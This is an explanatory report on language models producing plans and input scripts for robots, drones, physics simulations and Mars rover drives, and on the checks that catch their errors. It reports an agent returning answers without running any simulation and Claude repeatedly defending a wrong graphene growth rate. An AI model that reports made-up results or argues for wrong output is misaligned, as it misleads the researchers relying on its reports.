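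The checker found the remaining violations, but GPT-5 did not fix them in time. A factory can refuse to run such a plan, in which case the error causes a delay instead of a collision.

The number of states the checker explored grew roughly eight to eleven times with each added robot, from 170 to 1,378 to 14,618. A 25-second check is acceptable before a long production run, but at this rate a team of six or seven robots would need a different method.

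### When the rule is wrong

If the model mistranslates a rule, the checker will enforce the wrong rule. Lim and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that an expert has confirmed every formula, but they acknowledge that this assumption is hard to sustain when the rules change often.

Even the ordering formula above can be misunderstood. It allows the gear to move as soon as the pin has started moving. If the engineer meant that the pin must arrive first, a plan that sends both parts toward the board at nearly the same time would pass the check but could still cause a collision.

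Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, measured how often models make such mistakes. They had six models translate each of 15 requirements from real software documents five times. GPT 5.2 did best, with 83% of its formulas correct, and GPT 5-mini did worst, with 63%.

The models had particular trouble with exceptions. One requirement allowed manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of the translations were right. A typical wrong formula stated that override is permitted when neither condition holds, but did not forbid it when one does. The equivalent mistake in a factory would be to translate "robot 2 may enter the cell except while robot 1 is welding" as

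G (¬welding → may_enter)

An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so during welding this formula is true whatever robot 2 does. The checker would accept a plan that sends the robot into the cell during welding. The rule should be G (welding → ¬in_cell). Newcomb and Ochoa found 23 formulas with this kind of fault, which could be true even when the requirement was broken.

A rule about exclusive rights was nearly as hard. Only the person who started a call could talk, and everyone else could only listen. The models often formalized one half of the rule and omitted the other, and 27% of their translations were correct. In an aerospace example from *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a model read "unless" as a simple negation when the word meant "until a condition occurs".

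Making a rule too loose is more dangerous than making it too strict, because a loose rule produces no error message. Engineers usually notice when a rule is too strict, since the checker keeps rejecting plans they can see are fine.

*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) describes a partial safeguard in which a language model writes both a plan and a set of formal requirements, and an algorithm checks them for contradictions. If the order of events is not enough to decide whether a requirement holds, the algorithm returns "unknown". But if the model misunderstood the request, the plan and the requirements may contain the same mistake and therefore not contradict each other.

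Asking the user to clarify ambiguous wording also reduces errors but does not eliminate them, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). Newcomb and Ochoa recommend drawing formulas as timelines for engineers who do not read temporal logic. Testing each new formula on a few short runs, including one it should reject, would also help. A run with robot 2 in the cell during welding would expose the faulty formula at once.

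### Letting an algorithm settle the conflicts

Another approach is not to ask the language model who gets a shared machine first. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IMR-LLM*, divided the decisions for industrial robots this way in March 2026:

| Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Which operations each workpiece needs | Language model |
| Which robot performs each operation | Language model |
| Order of operations on one workpiece | Language model |
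| Order in which operations use a shared machine or robot | Scheduling algorithm |

The model's answers become a graph. An arrow from "polish part A" to "weld part A" means polishing comes first. A line without an arrowhead connects two operations that need the same machine or robot. The algorithm has to choose a direction for each of these lines without creating a cycle, because each operation in a cycle would wait for another and none could start.

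If four operations need one polishing table, they form six pairs, and there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to choose which operation goes first in each pair. Only 24 of these have no cycle, one for each possible order of the four operations. A model that writes down the dependencies pair by pair can easily produce one of the other 40 or leave some pairs out. When several operations compete, the algorithm in *IMR-LLM* schedules them first-in, first-out, in the order in which the model listed them, so the model can still affect how long the job takes.

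Su and colleagues tested the system on 50 manufacturing tasks, the most complex of which involve up to seven robots and 24 operations. The table shows how GPT-4o did on these when it had to make more of the ordering decisions.

| Ordering method | Programs that ran | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Model orders all operations | 8% | 0% |
| Model writes all dependencies | 44% | 36% |
| Model orders each workpiece, algorithm settles conflicts | 76% | 68% |

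The best competing system, an adapted version of the earlier method LiP-LLM, succeeded on 24%. *IMR-LLM* succeeded on 60% with the open model Qwen3-32B in place of GPT-4o. Newer models would probably order more of the operations correctly, but an algorithm can do this reliably with very little computation.

A plan counts as a success only if its schedule is also as short as the experts' reference, so a safe plan that takes one extra step fails. This strict standard can't explain the 0%, though, since hardly any of those programs ran.

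Most of *IMR-LLM*'s failures came from decisions left to the model, such as assigning an operation to a robot that could not reach the workpiece. The scheduling algorithm accepts such an assignment and produces a conflict-free schedule that the robots cannot carry out. The graph also covers only machines and robots, not the space between them, so two arms at neighboring stations could still collide. Su and colleagues ran a plan in simulation before running it on three real robot arms.

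### Drones that choose their own speed

Aircraft cannot always wait for a free station. Two drones approaching a point where their routes merge may both head for the same gap in traffic, with only seconds to resolve the conflict.

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (March 2026) let a language model control small delivery drones in BlueSky, an air traffic simulator. The three test scenarios have five or six routes with five drones on each. The model controls ten of the drones, and the other 15 or 20 follow fixed rules. At each time step, the model receives a description of one drone's speed, its distance from the next merging point or crossing, and the two nearest drones ahead. It replies with "accelerate", "hold" or "decelerate", so it can't make the drone turn or climb.

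The model was Qwen-Math-7B, a small open model. The researchers compared three versions:

- The base model had no special training.
- The supervised model learned from about 38,000 examples of what the fixed rules would do.
- The reinforcement-trained model produced four answers to each situation and received a higher reward for those that matched the rules.

The three versions chose the same action as the rules on 27%, 88% and 53% of new examples. The next table gives averages from ten simulated episodes per scenario. A near mid-air collision means that two drones came closer than a set distance. The paper does not specify that distance or the unit for flight time.

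| Scenario | Version | Near-collisions: total | Between two model-driven drones | With a rule-based drone | Success rate | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Base | 3.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 12% | 3.7 |
| A | Supervised | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 77% | 5.7 |
| A | Reinforcement | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 57% | 5.2 |
| B | Base | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 20% | 3.3 |
| B | Supervised | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 62% | 8.1 |
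| B | Reinforcement | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 27% | 6.9 |
| C | Base | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5% | 1.6 |
| C | Supervised | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 52% | 7.5 |
| C | Reinforcement | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 42% | 6.6 |

Supervised training helped most in every scenario, but one or two near-collisions per episode would still be far too many for real aircraft.

The base model's flights seem shortest because, as Sharifi and colleagues explain, near-collisions ended its episodes early. The caption of their table states that the average covers only successful drones. If so, the figure is still misleading, because collisions can remove longer flights from the average. For example, if three drones need 2, 6 and 8 minutes and collisions stop the two longer flights, the average for successful drones is 2 minutes, although none of them flew any faster. Flight times are comparable only between versions that complete similar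 flights.

The success rates also need caution. The paper defines them as the fraction of model-driven drones that finish without a near-collision, but reports a standard deviation of 0.58 for the base model in scenario C. Ten fractions between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation that large, so the calculation must differ from the definition. The near-collision counts give the same ranking of the three versions and are probably more reliable.

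### Two drones, one decision

With the base model, episodes averaged 2.3 near-collisions between two model-driven drones and 1.3 between a model-driven drone and a rule-based one. The difference per pair is larger, because ten model-driven drones form only 45 pairs with each other but 150 to 200 with the other drones. Not every pair meets, so these numbers don't give an exact risk per encounter.

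The forks in *DPBench* suggest a reason. Two drones flying at 20 meters per second, equally far from a merging point, will arrive together if both accelerate or both slow down at the same rate, so they need to choose differently. If one accelerates and the other slows down, each by 1.71 meters per second every second (the limit for the faster type of drone in the study), they will be about 43 meters apart along their routes after five seconds.

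When two drones are dangerously close and equally fast, the fixed rules pick an action at random for one and give the other the opposite action. A model trained on these examples is given one drone's situation at a time, so it can learn that both actions are acceptable but not which one the other drone is about to take. Supervised training still reduced near-collisions between model-driven drones to 0.8 per episode, perhaps because the drones' speeds differ in most encounters.

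Reinforcement training led to the fewest near-collisions between model-driven drones in scenario C. But in scenarios B and C, it led to slightly more near-collisions with rule-based drones than the base model had. Ten episodes are too few to show that the training made these encounters worse, but there is no sign that it made them safer. The reward depended on whether single decisions matched the rules, not on whether the drones stayed apart. Memory limits also kept the number of sampled answers low, so this is a weak test of reinforcement learning.

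The study has no comparison in which all the drones follow the fixed rules. The training examples came from these rules, so that comparison would show whether the language model adds any safety. The rules are also much faster. The base model took about 0.2 seconds per drone, and the time grew in proportion to the number of drones. Decisions for ten drones would take about 2 seconds, during which a drone at the study's highest speed would travel 90 meters.

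### Planning the traffic or steering through it

*AirTrafficGen* (Gould, De Ath and colleagues, 2025) had models plan all the traffic in advance to create exercises for trainee air traffic controllers. The model chooses a route, an entry time and one of two speeds for each aircraft, and a program then moves the aircraft along a graph whose points are 20 nautical miles apart. The program reports a conflict if two aircraft reach the same point at the same time or swap places between neighboring points. Checking only for shared points would miss the swap, in which the aircraft meet head-on.

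With 30 aircraft, random choices produced an average of 28.4 conflicting pairs. GPT-5 produced none in any of ten airspaces, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.9, and GPT-4.1 averaged 16. In one airspace where Gemini failed, it corrected its plan after receiving a message that named the conflicting aircraft.

These results don't show that planning ahead is safer than steering. GPT-5 is a much stronger model than Qwen-Math-7B, and it could set when each aircraft entered, which allows far more options than steering a drone already in the air. The simulated aircraft also kept exactly to their schedules. Real aircraft can arrive late, and a plan that separates two of them by a few minutes can fail if one is delayed by that long.

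A model that steers in a closed loop can respond to a delay, but it has to answer in time and may detect a conflict only when little room is left to avoid it. A growing record of its own errors can also make it less accurate, as in the running-sum tests. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models write a controller's radio messages over 36 turns. With the most detailed instructions, message quality collapsed as errors accumulated, but it recovered when the researchers replaced the models' earlier messages with the real controller's. The drones in BlueSky avoid this problem because each prompt describes only the current situation.

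Some factory systems combine planning with decisions made while the robots are working. In *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) let a language model or another program propose changes during the run. A change takes effect only after a fixed program has checked it against current workstation reservations, the required task order and the robots' remaining energy. The check depends on an up-to-date record of reservations, and it leaves collision avoidance to the robots' own controllers.

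In Nguyen Canh, Tran Viet and colleagues' *OSDAG* (2026), the language model normally writes the tasks and their dependencies once, before the robots start. A scheduler then gives each robot its next task as soon as the robot is free and the tasks that must come first are done. The plan therefore fixes the necessary order but not the timing. In simulated tabletop tasks with Gemini Flash, removing the dependencies made every run fail, because robots reached for the same object or acted too early. Keeping the dependencies but making each robot follow a fixed list was just as successful but slower, because robots waited for one task when they could have started another. A task in which robots hand objects to each other, for example, took 41.6 seconds instead of 26.

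## Scientific simulations that finish with wrong results

No real machine runs the plan after a scientific simulation, so nothing later exposes a latent failure. A script that sets the wrong temperature or omits a force usually still produces a number in the expected format.

The plan is an input script or a set of input files. Molecular dynamics programs calculate the forces between atoms and move every atom forward by a tiny time step, often millions of times. *Input script structure*, a manual page for one such program, LAMMPS, divides a script into four parts: initialization, system definition, simulation settings and the run. OpenFOAM, a free program for fluid flow, reads a folder of files. One file describes the mesh, the grid of small cells that fills the space, and others give the fluid's viscosity, its starting pressure and velocity, and the numerical methods. Finite-element programs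 such as MOOSE also divide the space into small pieces and solve equations for heat, flow or stress on them.

In *SwarmFoam*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write OpenFOAM's files one at a time, starting with the mesh, and check each against the files it depends on so that names and units agreed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 84% of 25 cases passed, but to pass, a simulation only had to run to completion. The researchers present one case as a success although its request asked for both a turbulence model and icoFoam, a solver for flow without turbulence. The run finished, but it can't have met both requirements.

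*CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test with 24 programming problems in fluid flow. Each program had to run, come close to a reference solution, and come closer as the mesh and time step became finer. The best model met all three conditions on 14% of the problems. Even this standard is lenient, because it allows a normalized mean squared error of 10%. The typical error can therefore be about a third of the size of the solution (the square root of 0.1 is 0.32).

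### Overlapping atoms

Many molecular simulations describe two uncharged atoms with the Lennard-Jones formula, which gives their energy at a distance r:

V(r) = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶]

Here σ is roughly the distance at which the atoms touch, and ε measures how strongly they attract each other. At the most stable distance, slightly more than σ, the energy is −ε. If a script places the atoms at half the contact distance, σ/r is 2 and the energy is

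V = 4ε(4,096 − 64) = 16,128ε

A model can easily cause such an overlap, for example by filling a box with molecules at random positions. The simulator does not reject the overlap but calculates a repulsive force of about 390,000ε/σ, whereas the formula's maximum attraction is about 2.4ε/σ.

Two real atoms released from this position would fly apart with 8,064ε of energy each. The simulated atoms gain too much energy because the simulator assumes that the force hardly changes during a step. LAMMPS's default time step for this kind of model is 0.005 in the formula's own units, with each atom's mass set to 1. In the first step, each atom moves ½ × 390,144 × 0.005², or about 4.9σ, far beyond the range of the repulsion. It leaves with about 59 times the energy it should have. In a liquid, it would land among other atoms and cause new overlaps.

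The remedy is energy minimization, which shifts the atoms toward lower energy without setting them in motion. Kumar, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *MDGYM*, give the usual order: minimization to remove clashes, equilibration to let temperature and pressure settle, and then the production run that supplies the measurements. In LAMMPS, the first and last of these can be as short as this:

```
minimize 1e-4 1e-6 1000 10000
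run 10000
```

LAMMPS accepts the "minimize" and "run" commands in either order. If "run" comes first and atoms fly out of the simulated box, the program normally stops with a message about lost atoms. But if the script also contains a thermostat, a routine that holds the temperature steady, the thermostat may remove the excess energy before any atoms escape. The run then continues with displaced atoms or distorted molecules. A later minimization finds only the stable arrangement nearest to the damaged structure, not to the one the user started with.

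### Settings that come too late

Order matters for ordinary settings too. According to the manual for LAMMPS, the program does not read the whole script before it starts. It reads one line at a time, and each command takes effect at once. Suppose a model wants two runs with a time step of 0.5 femtoseconds (a femtosecond, or fs, is a millionth of a billionth of a second) but writes:

```
run      100
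timestep 0.5
run      100
```

The first run uses the default time step, which is 1 fs in one of LAMMPS's common unit systems. The script therefore simulates 150 fs instead of 100, and half of its steps are twice as long as intended. LAMMPS's *Commands input* explains that global settings such as the time step have defaults, so a script needs commands for them only when it changes those defaults. This is convenient for people, but a late or missing command therefore causes no error.

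Other commands do fail when they come in the wrong place. The units and boundary type, for example, must be set before any atoms exist. Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) found in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* that GPT-5.4 routinely placed the command "run_style" before the command that creates the simulation box. Only 8 of its 30 scripts ran, the lowest share of the eight models tested. The researchers' grammar checker does not examine the order of commands. A trial run exposed the problem immediately, but neither check would have caught a misplaced "timestep".

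### Three femtoseconds instead of two

The same kind of mistake can be harmless or ruinous depending on its size. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors as benign, silent or loud. A loud error crashes the simulation or gives an obviously absurd result, while a silent error is a latent failure. In the paper's example, a user asks for a time step of 2 fs. Using 1 fs instead is a benign error, 3 fs is a silent one and 10 fs is a loud one.

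A short calculation shows why 3 fs is treacherous. A bond between oxygen and hydrogen vibrates about once every 9.5 fs. If the bond behaves like a spring, the standard integration method makes it vibrate too fast by the factor

arcsin(x) / x, where x = π × time step / period

The method becomes unstable when x exceeds 1, which for this bond means a step longer than about 3.03 fs.

| Time step | Simulated vibration | Classification |
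|---|---|---|
| 1 fs | 2% too fast | Benign |
| 2 fs | 9% too fast | Requested value |
| 3 fs | 44% too fast | Silent |
| 10 fs | Unstable | Loud |

With a 3 fs time step, the bond is just inside the stability limit, so its motion stays bounded but is badly wrong. The limit depends on what is in the simulation. Kumar and colleagues' rule for biological molecules is about 1 fs unless the script holds the fastest bonds rigid, so even the requested 2 fs may need another command that does this. If the script uses the shorter step but keeps the same number of steps, it simulates only half the intended time.

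Park and colleagues also measured silent errors in scripts meant to calculate how fast lithium ions spread through a battery liquid, using the average square of the distance they travel. GPT-5-mini, with a tool for searching the LAMMPS manual, got only 1 of 100 scripts right. The others used an option that subtracts the average movement of the selected atoms, here the lithium ions, instead of the whole liquid. If N ions move independently, this multiplies the result by 1 − 1/N. With ten ions the answer is 10% too low, which nobody would notice by looking at it.

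GPT-5 then marked the relevant manual passages for the smaller model, and the share of correct scripts rose to 66%. In a second task, on how well a material conducts heat, the same help raised the share from 42% to 72%. A committee of model reviewers then compared the script with the manual and raised it to 95%, mainly by noticing a missing option. Model review worked better here than in the two-plate laboratory protocol, probably because the reviewers had a document to check against.

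The full system, Paimon, then ran the battery simulation 30 times from request to result. Twenty-two runs had no errors and four had benign ones. The other four had serious errors that reached the user, all silent rather than loud. A single GPT-5 agent with the same instructions produced 12 silent errors and one loud one.

### How many answers were right

The benchmark by Kumar and colleagues covers a wider range of problems, with 169 tasks for LAMMPS and GROMACS, a program used mostly for biological molecules. Easy tasks involve calculating quantities such as temperature or energy, while hard ones involve properties such as stiffness or viscosity that need a special procedure. An agent succeeds if every number it reports is within 5% of the reference.

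In April and May 2026, the researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex. The table shows how far the agents got, as a share of all tasks at each level.

| Stage reached | Claude Code, easy | Codex, easy | Claude Code, hard | Codex, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started a simulation | 84% | 98% | 68% | 60% |
| Reported an answer | 33% | 37% | 25% | 24% |
| Correct answer | 21% | 21% | 4% | 4% |

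Claude Code succeeded on 7% of medium tasks and Codex on 4%. Many runs failed between setup and production, where a faulty minimization or equilibration spoils every later step. In GROMACS, Codex got 55 runs past initialization but only 15 through production, and Claude Code's count fell from 70 to 33.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the agents lack physical understanding rather than coding skill. Their data only partly support this. Syntax errors were the largest group of errors for both agents, and most failed tasks ended without any answer, a failure the user can see. The agents also had a tight time limit of five minutes plus three times the length of the reference simulation. The conclusion fits the hard tasks better. About 60% of the answers to easy tasks were right, compared with only about one in six of the answers to hard tasks. Five human experts got 87 of 95 quantities right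 across all levels.

Some of the reported numbers did not come from a simulation. Qwen3-Coder, running in the open-source program OpenHands, answered 58% of the easy tasks but started a simulation in only 23%. It got about 2% right. A checker could catch these made-up numbers without testing the physics, by rejecting any answer that has no simulation log.

### A box 3.3 times too large

Holbrook and colleagues tried to distinguish scripts that are correct from those that only run. Their software replaces variables with their values, checks the grammar, and then runs the script with every "run" command shortened to ten steps. A person compares the scripts that pass with a checklist of temperatures, dimensions, run lengths and other physical conditions.

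Eight models, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each wrote ten scripts for each of three tasks.

| Task | Passed grammar check | Ran for ten steps | Correct as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle an aluminum crystal at room temperature | 76 of 80 | 67 of 80 | 58 of 80 |
| Heat nickel from 300 to 2,500 K | 69 of 80 | 57 of 80 | 23 of 80 |
| Fire a niobium projectile at a niobium target | 48 of 80 | 13 of 80 | 1 of 80 |

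The second column includes scripts that ran only after the researchers replaced the description of the forces with one in which atoms exert no force on each other. This substitution helps locate errors, but it would hide overlapping atoms, since the atoms would no longer repel each other.

The impact task combines several units. The projectile should travel at 2 km/s, which is 20 ångströms per picosecond, the unit the script uses. Several models wrote 2000, which means 200 km/s.

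The researchers then made the automatic stages available to Claude Code as a tool. Claude Opus 4.7 produced correct scripts for all three tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for two. Sonnet's impact script passed every automatic stage, but the human reviewer found that the box was 3.3 times too large in each direction, which made its volume about 36 times too large. In niobium the atoms repeat every 3.3 ångströms, and the script multiplied by this spacing once too often, so a box meant to be ten spacings wide measures 109 ångströms instead of 33.

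Holbrook and colleagues take this as a reason to keep a person in the loop. But a program could have caught this particular error by comparing the dimensions of the box with those in the request, which none of the three automatic stages does.

### Wrong physics that looks right

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher with no experience of the simulation software MOOSE used language models to simulate the growth of graphene, a one-atom-thick layer of carbon. In this process, methane flows through a hot tube, reacts on a copper sheet and leaves carbon behind. The researcher used GPT-5.4 and later GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Asking for the whole simulation at once never produced a solution. Building it in six stages worked, but led to eight kinds of error.

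| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Geometry | The copper sheet is missing |
| Missing physics | Growth does not slow as the surface fills |
| Unsuitable software component | The chosen component can't take the gas density into account |
| Form of an equation | Gas transport ignores changes in density |
| Units or values | Gas enters four times too fast |
| Numerical stability | More than 100% of the surface is covered |
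| Coupling | The reaction uses a fixed methane level instead of the computed one |
| Confident misvalidation | The model defends a wrong result |

A "false summit" is a simulation that reaches a plausible-looking solution with the wrong physics. The error in gas transport is an example. As the gas heats up from 300 to 1,273 K, its density ρ falls to about a quarter and its speed u rises about fourfold. If Y is methane's share of the gas, ρuY should stay constant along the tube until methane reacts. Both models at first used a component that keeps uY constant instead. In a simple pipe without diffusion, this would make Y fall to 300/1,273, or 24%, of its starting value, although no methane had reacted. In the actual model, Y dipped slightly near the copper in one version and fell to 27% of its inlet value in another. Both drops looked as if the reaction were using up methane.

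"Silent drift" is a wrong value that later stages inherit. GPT set the gas speed at the inlet to 14.6 meters per second, and nobody noticed for 13 prompts. The test at that stage required the speed in the middle of the tube to be twice the inlet speed, which is true for any inlet speed, so the test could not catch the error. A hand calculation would have. At the low pressure and 300 K, about 1,750 cubic centimeters of gas enter the tube each second, and dividing by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 square centimeters gives 3.45 meters per second. The same calculation at the furnace's 1,273 K gives 14.6, so GPT probably used the wrong temperature.

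Claude made its most troubling error in modelling how fast graphene covered the copper. It left out the factor that slows growth as free surface runs out. It added the factor after a correction, but the new version contained an inverted density formula. In the simulation, graphene covered 98.5% of the surface after half a second. When the researcher questioned this result, Claude justified it with the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which gas arrives. When the researcher questioned it again, Claude gave a more detailed version of the same argument, and the third time it gave a different argument for the same conclusion.

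Chiang and He estimate that the growth was about 200 times too fast. The reaction rates in their final model imply a larger error, because coverage in that model takes about 29 minutes to approach its final level. Either way, a rough estimate made beforehand would have been enough to reject the result. A language model asked to explain a result is likely to produce an explanation whether the result is right or wrong. Asking it for the expected time before showing it the simulated one would probably be safer.

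Giving the models specific instructions from published research cut the number of prompts in the last stage from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude. Claude defended the wrong growth rate even with these instructions. The study follows one researcher on one problem, so it shows that such errors occur but not how often.

### Fixed rules around the model

Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, tried to prevent such errors in simulations of carbon dioxide stored underground. Claude Sonnet 4.6 interpreted the request and wrote part of the input file for GEOS, a simulator of rock and underground fluids, and ordinary software did the rest. The researchers designed the system around four ways a setup goes wrong.

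| What goes wrong | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| The model writes something the simulator can't accept | Current documentation and working examples in the prompt, then a check of the file's structure |
| Valid parts contradict each other or the request | Software calculates dependent values and compares the file with the request |
| A correction breaks a part that worked | Small edits only, each checked before the next run |
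| The run finishes with an undetected error | Checks of the results against physics and the request |

They tested the first two countermeasures in 80 attempts, 40 with a cloud of carbon dioxide rising through rock and 40 with a pair of wells. Each row below adds one component to the row above.

| Setup | Valid input file | Accepted result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With documentation and examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
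| With automatic corrections to the file | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With calculated starting conditions and well pressures | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The second row shows that a valid file can still be wrong. In the third row, all ten attempts at the rising cloud still had the wrong starting pressure and temperature, and nine of the ten well simulations had the wrong relation between the pressure in the wells and in the rock. These values depend on the density of the fluid at each depth, which software can calculate exactly. The automatic corrections also mattered. Without them, only 9 of 20 files led to an accepted result, even with the calculated values.

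Taverniers and colleagues developed their rules using these same two problems, so the perfect score does not show that the system can handle a new kind of problem. They acknowledge that a proper test would need problems withheld during development.

The system's limits on repair came from an early failure. A model rewrote a whole input file to remove some warnings and also removed the event that started the calculation, so GEOS exited without taking a single time step. The revised system tries a known correction first. If there is none, the model receives the request, the file and the error message, and proposes one local edit. Software applies the edit to a copy and checks the structure, the physical limits and whether the required parts are still there. If the edit fails, the original stays unchanged. The system doesn't repeat an edit that left the same error in the same place, and after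 a set number of attempts it asks a person.

The researchers tested this by breaking three working files, for example by changing a reference so that it pointed to a name that did not exist. A single edit repaired each file and left the rest of it unchanged. In the most complex case, the repaired simulation matched the original in all 495 comparisons of pressure, stress and displacement. However, the researchers had chosen faults that the system was built to repair, and all three faults stopped the simulation with an error message.

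### What each physical check misses

Researchers use physical checks to catch errors in results that look normal. The most common one tests whether mass or energy is conserved, meaning it can move around but can't appear or vanish. In the overlapping-atoms example, checking total energy would catch the error at the first step. But a conservation check only tests whether a simulation is consistent with itself, so it can miss a mistake in the setup. In one of Taverniers and colleagues' problems, the user asked to inject 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then monitor it until day 3,650. The language model's files specified 5 or 10 kilograms per second and never stopped the injection. At 10 kilograms per second, the simulation would store 12.5 times the requested amount, but it passed the mass balance check because the gas in the rock matched the gas injected. The mass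 balance in Claude's graphene model was also almost perfect.

Checking that values fall within permitted ranges has a similar weakness. The researchers planted seven errors in a working file and switched off the checks that normally precede a run. Four errors stopped the simulation and the physics checks caught a fifth, but the other two went undetected. One was a negative density for solid rock, which the output checks missed because they covered only fluid density. The other gave the sealing layer above the storage zone the same permeability as the zone itself, so it no longer acted as a seal. Each value was reasonable on its own, and the gas did not move far enough during the simulation to reveal the mistake. Comparing each layer's permeability with the requested value would find it. But the system's general permeability check requires only one value in the file to be within a factor of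 12 of the requested one, so it could miss a mix-up between layers.

Another approach is to simplify the problem until the answer is obvious. Chiang and He recommend switching off all reactions and comparing the methane at the two ends of the tube. If the two values differ by more than 0.01%, the transport equation is wrong. This test would have exposed the false loss of methane, but it can't find errors in the reactions.

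Taverniers and colleagues tested GEOS on one of the few problems with a known exact answer, a column of wet soil under a load, where a formula gives the pressure at every depth and time. They also used a finer mesh and smaller time steps.

| Cells | Longest time step | Largest pressure error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25 s | 1.05% |
| 80 | 0.25 s | 0.99% |
| 80 | 0.0625 s | 0.33% |

Doubling the number of cells barely changed the error. Without the formula, someone who refined only the mesh might have concluded that the result was accurate to within a tenth of a percent, when most of the error came from the time step. Refinement also can't reveal a wrong equation, because a graphene model without the factor that slows growth would still converge, but on the wrong answer. The exact solution covers only a single fluid in a simple column, so it is of little help in checking a simulation of carbon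 dioxide and brine in faulted rock.

When no formula exists, researchers can compare a result with an earlier simulation. In one test, Taverniers and colleagues made the first time step 1,000 times longer and turned off a feature that steadies the solver. The run finished and passed every physics check, but its results differed from the original by up to 8.6%. But even good references can disagree. When the team reran an expert's input file for a published benchmark, the amount of mobile gas in one region was within 1.6% of the official result, while the amount that had leaked into the seal there after 1,000 simulated years was more than three times the official figure.

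The researchers also tried a language model as an additional reviewer of input files. It found all 12 planted contradictions that the fixed checks did not cover. But it approved only one of the 12 correct files and sent the other 11 to a person, so the researchers left it out of the main system.

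## Mars rover drives planned by a language model

NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 meters across Mars on 8 December 2025 and 246 meters on 10 December, on routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built and operates the rover, describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world (*NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026).

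Nobody can retrieve a rover that gets stuck on Mars, whereas a researcher can correct a faulty simulation and run it again. An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. JPL's engineers therefore checked Claude's routes in several ways before sending them, and changed a route in at least one place.

### Why the whole plan goes at once

According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the commands had to travel 362 million kilometers, which takes a radio signal about 20 minutes. On the second drive, the rover averaged 98 meters per hour for two and a half hours. If an engineer on Earth had spotted a hazard in the rover's pictures and sent a command to stop, the pictures and the command would have spent a total of 40 minutes in transit while the rover drove another 66 meters.

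Sending one short move at a time would be safer but very slow. A 246-meter drive would take 25 ten-meter moves, and waiting 40 minutes for news of each one would add almost 17 hours. Engineers instead transmit a plan for the whole drive and see the results afterwards, so execution is open-loop for the model and the people on Earth.

The plan is a series of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Human planners usually place them no more than 100 meters apart. Fixed locations keep some errors from growing. If a plan consisted only of turns and distances, a 2-degree heading error at the start would put the rover almost 9 meters off course after 246 meters. A rover driving to a known location can correct its heading on the way if it knows its own position, but it can't correct a waypoint in the wrong place.

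### From orbital images to drive commands

JPL's engineers set up the planning in Claude Code and gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover. Claude then analyzed images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera orbiting Mars, along with slope data from elevation maps. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a continuous path with waypoints.

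Claude built the path from ten-meter segments, then critiqued its route and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format engineers developed for an earlier Mars mission.

The engineers ran these commands through JPL's digital twin of the rover. JPL says the test involved more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings a rover sends home about itself, and was meant to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic also mentions more than 500,000 variables, and adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. The number of variables doesn't measure how detailed the simulated ground was, and that detail matters more for finding hazards.

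People then reviewed the route, made some changes and sent the commands to Mars. According to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*, human drivers also determined the opening stretch of the second drive from the rover's pictures of the ground ahead, so JPL's description of the route as created "without the input of human route planners" is an overstatement.

### Sand ripples beside a narrow corridor

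The reviewers had ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen. These showed the sand ripples on both sides of one narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers split the route there more finely than Claude had. JPL's statement that the AI used "the same imagery and data" as human planners therefore can't be entirely right.

Anthropic does not explain why the finer split was better, but an example suggests why. Suppose a rover 3 meters wide drives through a corridor 5 meters wide, with 1 meter to spare on each side. Over 30 meters, the corridor curves so that its middle lies 2 meters from a straight line between its ends. A rover that drives straight from one end to the other will put its wheels 1 meter into the sand. An extra waypoint in the middle keeps the rover within half a meter of the corridor's center, because halving the distance between waypoints on a gentle curve cuts the deviation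 to a quarter.

This doesn't mean that Claude's original route would have trapped the rover. The rover never drove it unchanged, and it can steer between waypoints.

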